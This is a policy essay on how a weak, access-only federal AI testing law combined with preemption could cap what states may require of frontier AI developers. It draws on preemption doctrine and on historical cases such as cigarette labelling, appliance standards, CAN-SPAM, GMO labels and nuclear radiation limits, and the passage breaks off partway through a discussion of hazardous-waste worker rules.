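# Federal preemption of state AI safety laws: how a weak national testing law could become the limit on what states may require

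## How federal law overrides state law, and what an access-only testing law is

In the United States, federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters in AI policy because the states legislated first. California and New York have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since 2025, Congress has debated whether to replace such laws with a national rule or cancel them without a replacement. The Senate rejected cancellation on July 1, 2025, when it removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the debate exposed a lasting pressure to centralise. Several 2026 bills support this argument, as they would impose a federal duty on developers and bar state rules.

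An access-only testing law would require AI developers to let government experts test their models but would not let the government stop a release. Alone, it would be a modest addition to the law, but if Congress also barred states from regulating the same subject, testing access could become the most that any government in the country may require. Congress has not enacted a law that both compels access to models and overrides state law, so predictions about such a law's effect must rely on legal doctrine and what happened in other industries.

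### The Supremacy Clause

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer written for Congress, trace preemption doctrine to that sentence. Beyond settling particular conflicts, Congress can put some topics wholly off limits to state law if the Constitution gives it authority over them, as the National Constitution Center explains in an essay on the clause. The President generally cannot do this. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI, but Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the order preempts nothing by itself. Congress would have to pass the standard for it to override state law.

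Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court therefore reads a preemption clause that looks like an order to the states as a grant of rights to private parties. In an example from Adkins and colleagues, a clause barring state rules on airline fares and routes gives each carrier a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. An AI clause would presumably work the same way, giving developers a right to build and release models subject only to federal requirements. If federal law required only that developers give testers access, they would have no other legal duties on that subject.

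### Express and implied preemption

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law overrides state law, and how far the override reaches depends almost entirely on the wording. Courts read a bar on state laws "related to" a subject broadly. They read "covering" more narrowly, so that a federal rule displaces a state one only if it addresses most of the same subject. For AI, the most important wording is probably a ban on state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Such a ban overrides a state rule even when a company could easily obey both, as the Supreme Court held in 2012 when it struck down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses.

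The Supreme Court also relied on that formula in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). A Missouri jury had awarded more than $1 million to John Durnell, who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer and argued that the label should have carried a warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one. Seven justices held that the jury's verdict amounted to a state labelling requirement different from the federal one, and threw it out. The duty to warn came from the common law, the body of rules that judges develop through lawsuits, rather than from a statute. The word "requirements" covered that duty, whereas the Court had earlier held that "a law or regulation", in a statute on boat safety, did not block such suits. The choice of noun in an AI bill will therefore strongly affect whether people harmed by a model can still sue under state law.

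Implied preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it from the structure and purpose of the federal law, and it comes in two kinds.

Field preemption arises where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. It displaces even state laws that agree with the federal scheme. In a 1947 case on grain warehouses, the Supreme Court displaced state claims in fields that federal law occupied, even where the federal standards were less strict.

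Conflict preemption is narrower and has two branches. Impossibility preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws at once. The Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, which together leave a grower with no avocado to sell. Obstacle preemption applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate a federal purpose. In 2000, for example, the Court held that lawsuits demanding airbags would defeat a federal plan to let carmakers choose among restraint systems.

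Even when a statute has an express preemption clause, courts can also find implied preemption, so a state law that the clause doesn't cover can still be preempted if it obstructs the statute's purpose. Justice Thomas has rejected this second kind, called obstacle preemption, outright, and Justice Gorsuch has joined him, though Adkins and colleagues described theirs as a minority view in 2023. Thomas also wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), in which the Court declined to treat a wounded soldier's state-law negligence claims against a military contractor as preempted. If Congress wanted to be sure of displacing state AI laws, it would be wise to say so in the statute.

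### Savings clauses and the presumption against preemption

A savings clause keeps named kinds of state law in force despite the federal statute. The strongest kind says that nothing in the statute preempts those laws, and courts have applied that language as written. A weaker kind says only that complying with federal law does not excuse a company from liability under state law. Because the airbag statute had a clause of this weaker kind, the Court read the express preemption clause narrowly, but it held that the savings clause did not protect the plaintiff from implied preemption. Other savings clauses preserve existing legal remedies. Courts have read these to mean that federal law does not take over the whole field but still overrides any state rule that conflicts with it.

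The reach of a federal preemption law can depend on a few words, as it did in the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Federal law bars state rules related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and of the brokers who hire them, but exempts "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked vehicle, and he sued the broker for hiring a carrier with a poor safety rating. Congress had extended the bar to brokers in 1995, and the appeals courts had split over whether a claim about hiring counted as one about motor vehicles. In May 2026 the justices held unanimously that it did, so the suit could proceed.

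Under the presumption against preemption, courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, including their power to protect health and safety, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". A state defending its AI safety law against an express preemption clause could not count on this presumption. The Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply to express clauses at all. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, while another keeps the presumption for areas that states have historically regulated.

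### Floors and ceilings

The kinds of preemption describe how federal law displaces state law, but federal laws also differ in how much room they leave states. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, even if that rule is weak. Buzbee (2009) describes floors as the common arrangement in American regulation and ceilings as much rarer.

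If a state's rule has strictness *s* and the federal rule has strictness *f*, a company must meet the stricter of the two, max(*s*, *f*), when the federal rule is a floor, but only *f* when it is a ceiling. Choosing a ceiling instead of a floor therefore loses the public max(*s* − *f*, 0) in strictness, which is zero unless the state's rule is stricter than the federal one.

Take the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident to the authorities, where a shorter deadline is a stricter rule.

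| State deadline | Federal deadline | What a company owes under a floor | What it owes under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 72 hours | none | 72 hours | no report |

In the first row, the ceiling gives the company twelve extra days to report. In the second, it changes nothing because the federal rule is already stricter. The last row matters most for an access-only law, because a preemption clause can cover more than the law itself regulates. Such a law might contain no reporting duty, yet if its preemption clause covered all of AI safety, it would override the state deadline without replacing it.

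The ceiling can also be narrower. In *Durnell* it covered only pesticide labels, and the Supreme Court noted that a state may still ban a pesticide outright. By contrast, the Clean Air Act's clause on new cars, quoted by Adkins and colleagues, forbids states to require "certification, inspection, or any other approval" of emissions controls before a car's first sale. A similar clause for AI models would rule out state licensing.

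Often two rules cannot be ranked on a single scale, although the arithmetic above assumes they can. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan differs in kind from a duty to hire an independent evaluator, an outside body that assesses a developer's models or safety practices. If a federal clause bars "different" state requirements, that difference is enough to preempt the state's rule. A state rule that mirrors the federal one has generally survived such clauses, and the state may even add a right to damages that federal law lacks.

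### A scale of federal power over AI models

Laws on AI models can be strict in several ways, but the most important is what they let officials do with a model they are worried about. The options are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Voluntary testing: developers decide whether to hand over a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, works on this footing.
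2. Compelled access: developers must let government test their models, and the results go to officials and perhaps back to the developer.
3. Compelled access with published findings: the public, customers, insurers and courts also learn what the testers found.
4. Corrective orders: officials can make a developer fix a fault, add a safeguard or restrict a product.
5. Licensing: nobody may release a model until an authority has approved it.

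An access-only law is on the second step, or on the third if testers may publish their findings. It improves on the first step because a developer with something to hide can no longer refuse access. But a tester who finds a dangerous capability can only report it and hope someone else acts.

Congress took 25 years to give federal regulators the power to refuse a pesticide. According to the Supreme Court, the original 1947 act required manufacturers to register their products with the Secretary of Agriculture, who could not refuse to register any of them. Congress rebuilt the system in 1972. Today EPA reviews a product's formula and test data before registering it, can demand new warnings later, and can suspend or cancel a registration. The parallel with AI is loose, because registering a product demands less than testing it.

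### The concern about a weak ceiling

Suppose Congress passes an access-only law and in the same act bars states from regulating the safety of AI models. Federal testers then find that a model about to go on sale gives substantial help with building a weapon. They tell the developer, who disagrees and releases it. The federal agency cannot order a fix or a delay, and states can no longer require one. Only Congress can strengthen the law, and until it does, all the law requires of developers is to give testers access.

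Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, gives reasons to doubt that Congress would later improve on a weak ceiling. He calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because it puts the whole decision in one institution at one moment, which exposes it to legislative inertia, outdated information and capture by the regulated industry. Under a floor, other governments can correct the mistake. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, whom Adkins and colleagues quote, adds that competition from the states makes Congress a more honest regulator. Companies that want a single national rule also have a reason to accept a fairly strict one while state laws stand, but they lose that reason once they have the ceiling.

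The case for uniformity is serious, however. Under a federal floor, the stricter of the federal and state rules applies, so a developer that sells one model nationwide must satisfy the strictest state on every point. A single legislature can then in effect set policy for people who never elected it. State rules may also conflict outright. Defenders of preemption argue that expert federal agencies with a national view will make better rules than state legislators, judges and juries, and that companies plan better when they know the rules in advance. The argument from expertise supports preemption much more strongly when an agency can act on what it knows than when a law gathers expert findings but gives nobody the authority to use them.

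Congress chooses separately how strong a federal law is and whether it preempts state law. It could pass an access-only law with a sentence preserving stricter state rules. That law would be a weak floor, under which federal testers would supply information and states could act on it. Congress can also set a strong floor, as it did in the federal hazardous-waste statute, which requires permits for disposal sites and still lets states impose requirements "more stringent" than its own.

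Congress can also give a ceiling a sunset, a date on which it expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, a June 2026 House draft called the Great American AI Act would override state rules aimed at model development for only three years. With a sunset, the states get their authority back if Congress does nothing, whereas a permanent ceiling stays in place until Congress acts to remove it.

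A federal ceiling can also be strong. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm), and let the federal government block unsafe models. States would lose authority under that draft, as they would under an access-only ceiling, but federal officials who found a dangerous model could keep it off the market.

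## Weak federal rules that cancelled stronger state ones: cigarettes, appliances, email and food labels, 1965–2016

Congress has expressly barred stricter state rules several times, and four of those laws are old enough to show what followed. They cover cigarette warnings, the energy efficiency of household appliances, junk email, and labels on genetically engineered food. Each time, states had passed or were preparing rules that an industry disliked, and the industry asked Congress for a single national rule. Cigarette companies got a mild warning, email marketers got a rule they could accept, and food companies got more than five years of delay. Appliance makers eventually got standards that made them redesign their products. These cases stand out because the federal rule was weak, at least at first, so they show how a weak ceiling works but are little evidence of how often Congress creates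 one.

### Cigarettes

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, adopted a rule that would have required cigarette packs and advertisements to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. States began to act as well, and New York passed a labelling law in 1965. The tobacco companies had resisted warnings for years, but they now lobbied Congress for a single mild warning because they preferred it to a blunt one from the FTC and a different one from each state.

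The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required every pack to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1, 1966. It required no warning in advertisements. Its preemption clause barred anyone, including the states and the FTC, from requiring any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on a pack, or any such statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. The companies accepted a small warning on the side of the pack and in return kept warnings out of their advertising.

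The part of the override that covered advertising was due to expire on July 1, 1969. As the date approached, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television, the FTC again proposed warnings in advertisements, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising. Congress responded with a tougher law, the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It changed the warning to say that smoking "is dangerous to your health" and took cigarette commercials off the air from January 1971.

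Congress also widened the override and left out the sunset. States could now impose no "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the federal label. The 1965 law had stopped states from requiring warnings in advertisements, and the new wording stopped them from regulating the advertisements at all for health reasons. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the 1965 clause blocked no lawsuits, but that the 1969 clause blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried clearer warnings. The sunset did make Congress return to the subject and pass something stronger, but the industry used the occasion to make its protection broader and permanent.

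In 1999 the Massachusetts attorney general issued rules banning outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Inside shops in the same zones, advertisements had to hang at least five feet above the floor, out of a small child's line of sight. In *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001), five Supreme Court justices held that federal law preempted these rules for cigarettes. The state had argued that it was regulating the location of advertisements, not their content, and that its concern was children. The majority answered that a concern about children smoking is a concern about smoking and health, and that the federal preemption clause covered both location and content.

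*Lorillard* is weaker evidence against federal ceilings than it first appears, because Massachusetts would probably have lost most of its cigarette advertising rules even without the federal cigarette clause. The Court struck down the same rules for cigars and smokeless tobacco, which the clause did not cover, on free speech grounds, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*. It upheld the state's restrictions on how shops display tobacco products.

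Congress gave states back some of their lost power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009. States may now restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of cigarette advertising, but they still can't require their own pack warnings. The law also put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to let a new product onto the market. It barred states from setting their own product standards but left them free to restrict or ban sales.

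States therefore waited about forty years to regain control over where cigarette advertisements could appear, and they have been barred from requiring their own pack warnings since 1966. The damage was limited because the federal law, though weak, blocked only a narrow set of state rules. States still taxed cigarettes, banned smoking indoors and sued the manufacturers, and the industry removed its billboards under a 1998 settlement with 46 states.

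### Appliance efficiency

California created an energy commission in 1974 with power to set minimum efficiency standards for appliances, and New York had standards for some products by 1976. According to *State Standards for Nationwide Products Revisited* (Klass, 2010), the first federal law, from 1975, relied instead on test procedures, labels and voluntary targets. It let states go further if they showed a substantial local need and did not interfere with interstate commerce.

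The states' activity then pushed Congress towards mandatory standards. Nadel and Goldstein (1996), in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards*, recount that when President Carter proposed them, manufacturers used the bill to rein in the states. (Goldstein worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, or NRDC, an environmental group that fought and later negotiated over these rules, so this is a participant's account.) The 1978 law required the Energy Department to set standards for thirteen products, and those standards would preempt state ones. Even a finding that a product needed no standard would preempt state standards, although a state could ask for an exemption.

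The Reagan administration used that provision after Congress refused its request to repeal the programme. The department issued what became known as "no-standard standards" for clothes dryers and for kitchen ranges and ovens in December 1982, and for refrigerators, freezers, water heaters, furnaces and both kinds of air conditioner in August 1983. Two years before the first of these, under Carter, the department had proposed standards for all eight product types. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Herrington* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the determinations had "preempted state regulation without imposing any federal regulation at all".

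The department's reasoning was weak. The statute ruled out any standard that would not save a "significant" amount of energy, so the department set a far higher threshold for significance. One of its officials told Congress that the department had decided to have no standards before it wrote the tests for significance.

The department treated the loss of state standards similarly. It said that if every state had standards as strict as California's and lost them all, national energy use would rise by 0.95 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) a year. The whole country then used a little over 70. Because the department had earlier called a saving of 1.6 quads environmentally insignificant, it concluded that an increase of 0.95 must be insignificant too. The judges replied that nobody had shown the two effects to be symmetrical, since extra consumption might, for instance, require new power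 plants.

The determinations displaced fewer state rules than they could have. A state that petitioned for an exemption before December 28, 1983 kept its rules until the department decided the petition (Charo, Stearns and Case, *Overview of Legal Issues*, 1986). Of the 47 states with some kind of appliance standard, 24 petitioned.

On July 16, 1985, the court set the determinations aside. It found that the significance tests violated the statute, and it faulted the department for ignoring technology newer than 1980 and for refusing to let challengers question its staff. The ruling suspended preemption until the department issued new standards.

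California adopted strict two-stage standards for refrigerators and central air conditioners in 1984, and by 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York each had standards for at least one product. According to Nadel and Goldstein, this spread of state standards led manufacturers to negotiate. They offered NRDC national standards in exchange for stronger preemption, and the two sides reached a deal by mid-1986.

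President Reagan pocket-vetoed the resulting bill late that year. Washington State legislators then took up *SB 5883* (1987), which would have enacted the vetoed federal standards as state law. Congress passed the bill again by large margins, and Reagan signed it on March 17, 1987.

The National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987 bars any "State regulation concerning the energy efficiency or energy use" of a product once a federal standard for it takes effect. This time Congress wrote the standards into the statute. A refrigerator with automatic defrost and a freezer on top, made from 1990 onwards, could use at most

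23.5 × *AV* + 471 kilowatt-hours a year,

where *AV* is the adjusted volume in cubic feet. For an adjusted volume of 20 cubic feet, the limit is 941 kilowatt-hours. The average new refrigerator in 1972 had used 1,726.

Congress also included a penalty for delay. The Energy Department had to decide whether to tighten the refrigerator standards. If it published no final rule before January 1, 1990, California's stricter standards would apply there from 1993. If it had still published nothing two years later, other states' rules would also revive, for refrigerators made from 1995. The department issued its rule in 1989, and the industry did not challenge it in court.

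Average consumption had fallen to 653 kilowatt-hours by 1994. Nadel and Goldstein put the projected benefits of the federal standards at about three times their costs, but acknowledged that electricity prices and utility rebates also helped. The Heritage Foundation's *Energy Efficiency Standards*, which opposed the legislation, argued that refrigerators had already improved by 48% since 1972 without a mandatory federal standard. That is true, but California had standards for part of that time. Several other states considered copying them in the early 1980s and found little left to gain, because California's rules had already changed what manufacturers sold elsewhere.

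The federal programme later stalled, and federal law kept the states from making up for it with stricter standards of their own. By 2007 the department had missed all 34 of its statutory deadlines for setting standards. Congress's auditors estimated that the delays would cost at least $28 billion in energy savings by 2030. A state could get a waiver only by proving "unusual and compelling" local interests, and Klass found that, as of 2010, the department had never granted one. It refused California, the only state to apply, in 2006, though an appeals court later ordered it to reconsider. Under the more generous waiver clause for car emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency had granted all 54 of California's requests at least in part.

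The federal limit on state appliance standards is now 39 years old. In April 2026 the Federal Register (2026) still described federal requirements as generally superseding state ones. That July the Department of Energy proposed changing how it sets standards, in *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026). Walton's *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (2026) reports that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but did not want the changes to apply to standards already final. They have good reason to be careful. States will probably write their own standards if the department rescinds many federal ones, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*.

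### Junk email

By 2003 more than half the states had laws against deceptive commercial email, and Congress had considered and dropped dozens of bills. California went much further with Senate Bill 186, which became law on September 23, 2003 and was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. It prohibited unsolicited email advertising sent from California or to a California address, and required senders to get the recipient's consent in advance (opt-in). Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. The legislature's findings in the *California Business and Professions Code* (2003) put spam at roughly 40% of all email traffic in the country.

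*Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1*, a lawyers' newsletter article (Archie, 2003), reports that marketers "aggressively lobbied" Congress for a federal law to preempt the most disruptive parts of California's spam law before it took effect. President Bush signed such a law, the CAN-SPAM Act, on December 16, 84 days after California's law was signed. The federal act took effect on January 1, the same day California's law was due to.

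The federal rule is opt-out, so a company may email anyone until that person asks it to stop. The company must identify the message as advertising and must not use misleading headers or subject lines. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot. Congress also let the FTC set up a national do-not-email list, but in 2004 the agency advised against one because it believed spammers would misuse it.

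The federal law overrides every state rule that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", unless the rule "prohibits falsity or deception". It therefore cancelled a consent rule in Delaware and a similar one in California that had not yet taken effect. It left general law on trespass, contracts and torts alone, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2003) advised clients that December. Washington State's law also survived because it dealt only with deception, and the Washington State Attorney General's *Federal Law* presents the federal statute as a second tool for consumers. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that the exception for falsity or deception did not save an Oklahoma law that punished immaterial errors in an email's header.

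The case for a uniform national rule was stronger for email than in the other cases. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so a sender can't easily tell which state's law applies, and Congress gave that as a reason for the Act. In practice, the strictest state's law would have governed every mailing list in the country. California's rule also probably wouldn't have reduced spam much. The worst spammers forge their headers and often work from abroad, and they would have ignored an opt-in law just as they ignored the opt-out one. The override mostly affected marketers who obey the law, and nearly 23 years later they can still send Californians email they have not agreed to receive.

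### Genetically engineered food

Vermont's governor signed Act 120 in May 2014. From July 1, 2016, it required food companies to state on the package if a product was made with genetic engineering, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if enough neighbouring states did the same.

The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, sued and failed to get an injunction. It and its allies in farming and biotechnology had more success in Congress, where the House passed a bill in July 2015 that would have blocked state labelling laws and left federal disclosure voluntary. The Senate would not accept that, and its own version stalled in March 2016. By then some companies had stopped waiting. General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide because labelling them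 just for one small state would cost too much.

The compromise became law on July 29, 2016. It required companies to disclose genetically engineered food under the name "bioengineered", but let them choose between words, a symbol and a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Agriculture Department can audit companies and publish the results, but it cannot fine them or recall products for a missing disclosure. The law forbids states to "directly or indirectly establish" or "continue in effect" labelling requirements for genetically engineered food. A state can enforce a disclosure rule only if it is identical to the federal one.

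The federal statute overrode Vermont's law immediately, 28 days after it took effect, but gave the department two years to write the national disclosure rule. The department published the rule in December 2018, five months late. Companies could comply voluntarily from 2020, and disclosure became mandatory on January 1, 2022. No government in the United States required the disclosure during the five years and five months between the override and that date.

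People can disagree about how much shoppers lost. Many of them wanted the information, but the scientific case for requiring it was weak. The National Academies of Sciences, which advise the federal government, reported in May 2016 that they had found no good evidence that genetically engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

### The gap between the override and the federal rule

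The food law's delay resulted from the way Congress drafted it, and the other statutes did better or worse on the same point.

| Federal action | Override begins | Federal duty begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packs, 1965 act | January 1, 1966 | January 1, 1966 | None |
| Cigarette advertisements, 1965 act | January 1, 1966 | 1972, when FTC orders required warnings | About six years |
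| Appliances, "no-standard" determinations | 1983–84, for states that had not petitioned | Never | No end date, until a court intervened in 1985 |
| Refrigerators, 1987 act | January 1, 1990, for existing state standards | January 1, 1990 | None |
| Commercial email, 2003 act | January 1, 2004 | January 1, 2004 | None |
| Genetically engineered food, 2016 act | July 29, 2016 | January 1, 2022 | Five years and five months |

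If Congress overrides state law before the federal rule takes effect, neither imposes the duty in the meantime. Congress can avoid this gap by having the override begin when the federal rule does. The 1987 appliance law did so for state standards already in force, though it blocked most new ones immediately. Congress can also write the federal duty into the statute, as it did for cigarette packs and email, to avoid waiting for an agency.

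An access-only testing law for AI would be likely to create a gap like Vermont's. An agency would first have to decide which models to test, what to test for and how to protect developers' secrets. If the override began on the day of enactment, developers would have no obligations under either federal or state law until the agency finished. Vermont's gap lasted five years and five months, which is longer than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On any subject that the override covered but the federal law did not regulate, the gap would be permanent.

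### How well the comparison fits AI testing

The cigarette and food laws concern what a company must tell its customers, and the federal email law is largely about what a sender must tell a recipient. They are therefore a fair guide to what could happen to state AI laws that require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. They are a poorer guide to licensing, since none of the state rules in those three cases required official approval before a sale. The harm from losing the state rule was also mostly gradual, and a legislature could correct it later, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public.

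The federal cigarette warning was mild, but every smoker could read it. An access-only AI testing law might give test results only to officials and the developer. In that respect it would be worse than the cigarette law, because it could cancel a state's public disclosure rule without giving residents any federal disclosure in its place.

The appliance case is the best argument for accepting a ceiling. Manufacturers got uniformity, and the public got stricter standards than most states would have written alone. But the conditions were unusual. Environmental groups had a court victory and several active state programmes to bargain with. The bill that overrode state rules also set the national standards, so the groups did not have to rely on a promise of later ones. States also kept and used their authority over products that the federal government had not yet covered. A Massachusetts law on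 efficient lamps, for example, helped bring about national lamp standards in 1992. An AI law that barred states from regulating any aspect of model safety would leave them no uncovered area in which to try out new rules.

The ruling in *Herrington* would be hard to repeat under a law that only told a federal agency to test AI models. The court could set aside the Energy Department's refusal to regulate because Congress had told the department to set standards wherever they would save significant energy at a justified cost. Under the AI law, a challenger could perhaps sue the agency for failing to test, but no court could order it to set a safety standard that wasn't in the statute.

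Supporters of an access-only law can also cite the appliance history, because the federal programme began with measurement. The 1975 law set up test procedures and labels with no mandatory minimum, and three years later Congress ordered mandatory standards based on those tests. Testing AI models might lead to standards in the same way. But in 1975 Congress had left the states free to go further, and state standards did more than any federal test result to persuade the federal government to act.

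## How much federal oversight it takes to displace state law: court rulings, 1971–2011

Congress explicitly told states to stop regulating cigarette labels, commercial email and engineered food. Often, though, it sets up a federal regulator without making clear what states may still do, and judges have to decide. Between 1971 and 2011, federal courts did this for nuclear plants, hazardous-waste workers, medical devices, cars and boats. If Congress passed a vaguely worded access-only AI testing law, judges would turn to these rulings to interpret it.

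The strictness of the federal limits had little effect on the rulings. In most of the cases, the judges asked whether a federal body had decided the safety question and whether the state's rule would undo that decision.

### Nuclear power

In June 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, let the Northern States Power Company start building a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi about 35 miles from Minneapolis. The company also applied to the state's new pollution agency for a permit to release radioactive waste. Two University of Minnesota scientists objected that the federal limits offered too little protection, and the agency hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a former federal health official, to advise it. Although Tsivoglou thought people tended to exaggerate the dangers of radiation, he recommended limits that would have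 cut the permitted doses to an estimated 2 or 3% of what the AEC allowed, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor.

The state agency approved a permit on May 12, 1969, and its director notified the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the permit included special conditions on radioactive waste (Badalich, 1969). A draft that Minnesota had sent to the AEC capped radioactive gas from the plant's stack at a yearly average of 0.01 curies a second (Atomic Energy Commission, 1969). The company had proposed a federal limit of 0.48 curies a second, 48 times as high, which the AEC was still reviewing in January 1970 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1970).

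The company expected typical emissions of about 0.01 curies a second, so it could often have met the state's limit, but it wanted room to exceed it. It feared that when the river ran low, radioactivity in the discharged water would exceed the state's limits and force the plant to shut down. In February 1970 it agreed to obey those limits but continued its lawsuit against them.

Northern States Power Company won in the district court and then, by two votes to one, in the federal appeals court. Chief Judge Matthes (1971), in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota*, held that the federal government had exclusive authority over the construction and operation of nuclear plants, including their radioactive releases. Both sides accepted that the Atomic Energy Act did not expressly bar state limits and that the company could comply with both state and federal limits.

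The majority inferred the bar on state radiation rules mainly from a 1959 amendment. The amendment let the AEC hand control of some radioactive materials to a state by agreement, but not control of reactors. It also preserved state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Matthes reasoned that neither provision would make sense if states could already regulate radiation. The majority also relied on a committee report that ruled out dual regulation, on the detail of the federal licensing system, and on the risk that "overprotective" states would stunt the industry.

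Judge Van Oosterhout, dissenting, treated the federal limits as a minimum that states could make stricter. He argued that Congress knew how to bar state regulation expressly. In 1959 a committee lawyer had suggested an express bar, citing Minnesota's own regulations, but the AEC's lawyer had preferred to leave the details to the courts. The trial court had also refused to hear evidence on whether Minnesota's limits were reasonable, so nobody had established that the limits would hold back nuclear power.

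The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling on April 3, 1972, without writing an opinion. An Illinois appeals court treated the affirmance as conclusive in *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Pollution Control Board*. Currie's *Opinion of the Board* records that the Illinois Pollution Control Board had to consider what was left of its open permit cases for four nuclear stations and a fuel reprocessing plant.

The AEC then tightened its own rules considerably. Its staff had drafted modest changes in July 1968. In March 1969, a few weeks after Tsivoglou reported, they proposed cutting the limit on radioactivity in discharged water to 1% of the existing one, and a later draft cut the limit for gases to 10%. Commissioner Theos Thompson opposed the cuts as unnecessary. In December 1970 the AEC settled for a general instruction to keep releases "as low as practicable".

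In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Numerical Guides for Design Objectives and Limiting Conditions for Operation* set numerical design targets for each reactor. The yearly dose to any member of the public was to be no more than 5 millirem from gases and 3 millirem from water. The binding exposure standard stayed at 500 millirem, so the new targets were 1% and 0.6% of it. Minnesota's permit limited releases rather than doses, but its limits, like the new targets, were a few per cent or less of the old federal limits.

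The public therefore got something close to Minnesota's limits about six years later, though as design targets. The AEC's staff had begun revising its limits before the dispute, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history suggests that the controversy was an unstated reason for the much deeper cuts. Even Thompson accepted that other states would probably copy Minnesota if the AEC did not lower its limits, but the ruling prevented them from doing so. Minnesota took part in the hearings on the new federal numbers as one participant among several.

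In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but it left states a way to refuse plants. A 1976 California law barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated method for disposing of high-level waste. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, federal district courts at first struck down both this law and a New York City one.

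The justices upheld California's law unanimously. They said a ban based on radiation safety would have been invalid, but California had given an economic reason, which was that reactors with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for them. States had always decided whether they needed more power stations and what kind to build. A federal licence meant that a plant was safe enough to build, but did not settle whether it was worth building. The Court declined to investigate whether economics was the legislature's real motive.

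Oddly, this meant that California could refuse to have a reactor even though Minnesota could not require one to be cleaner. The Court added another exception in 1984. It held, by five votes to four, that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive award under Oklahoma law over the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, a worker at a nuclear fuel plant. A jury could therefore punish a company for endangering people, even though only federal regulators could set the safety standards.

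The nuclear cases only weakly support the idea that light federal oversight displaces state law. The Atomic Energy Commission's numerical limits were loose, but its powers were about as strong as those of any American regulator. Until 1954 the federal government owned all the country's reactors and nuclear fuel, and afterwards nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence. AI developers have never been under similar federal control.

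### Hazardous-waste workers

*Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) is more worrying for states, because the federal government had set training standards without requiring workers to hold a licence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required most workers at hazardous-waste sites to have 40 hours of instruction and three days of supervised field experience.

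Illinois passed two licensing acts in 1988. They required labourers to complete 40 hours of training in a state-approved programme and pass a written exam, and crane operators to have 4,000 hours of experience. The acts' declared purposes were to promote job safety and to protect "life, limb and property". A trade association of waste companies challenged the acts in court.

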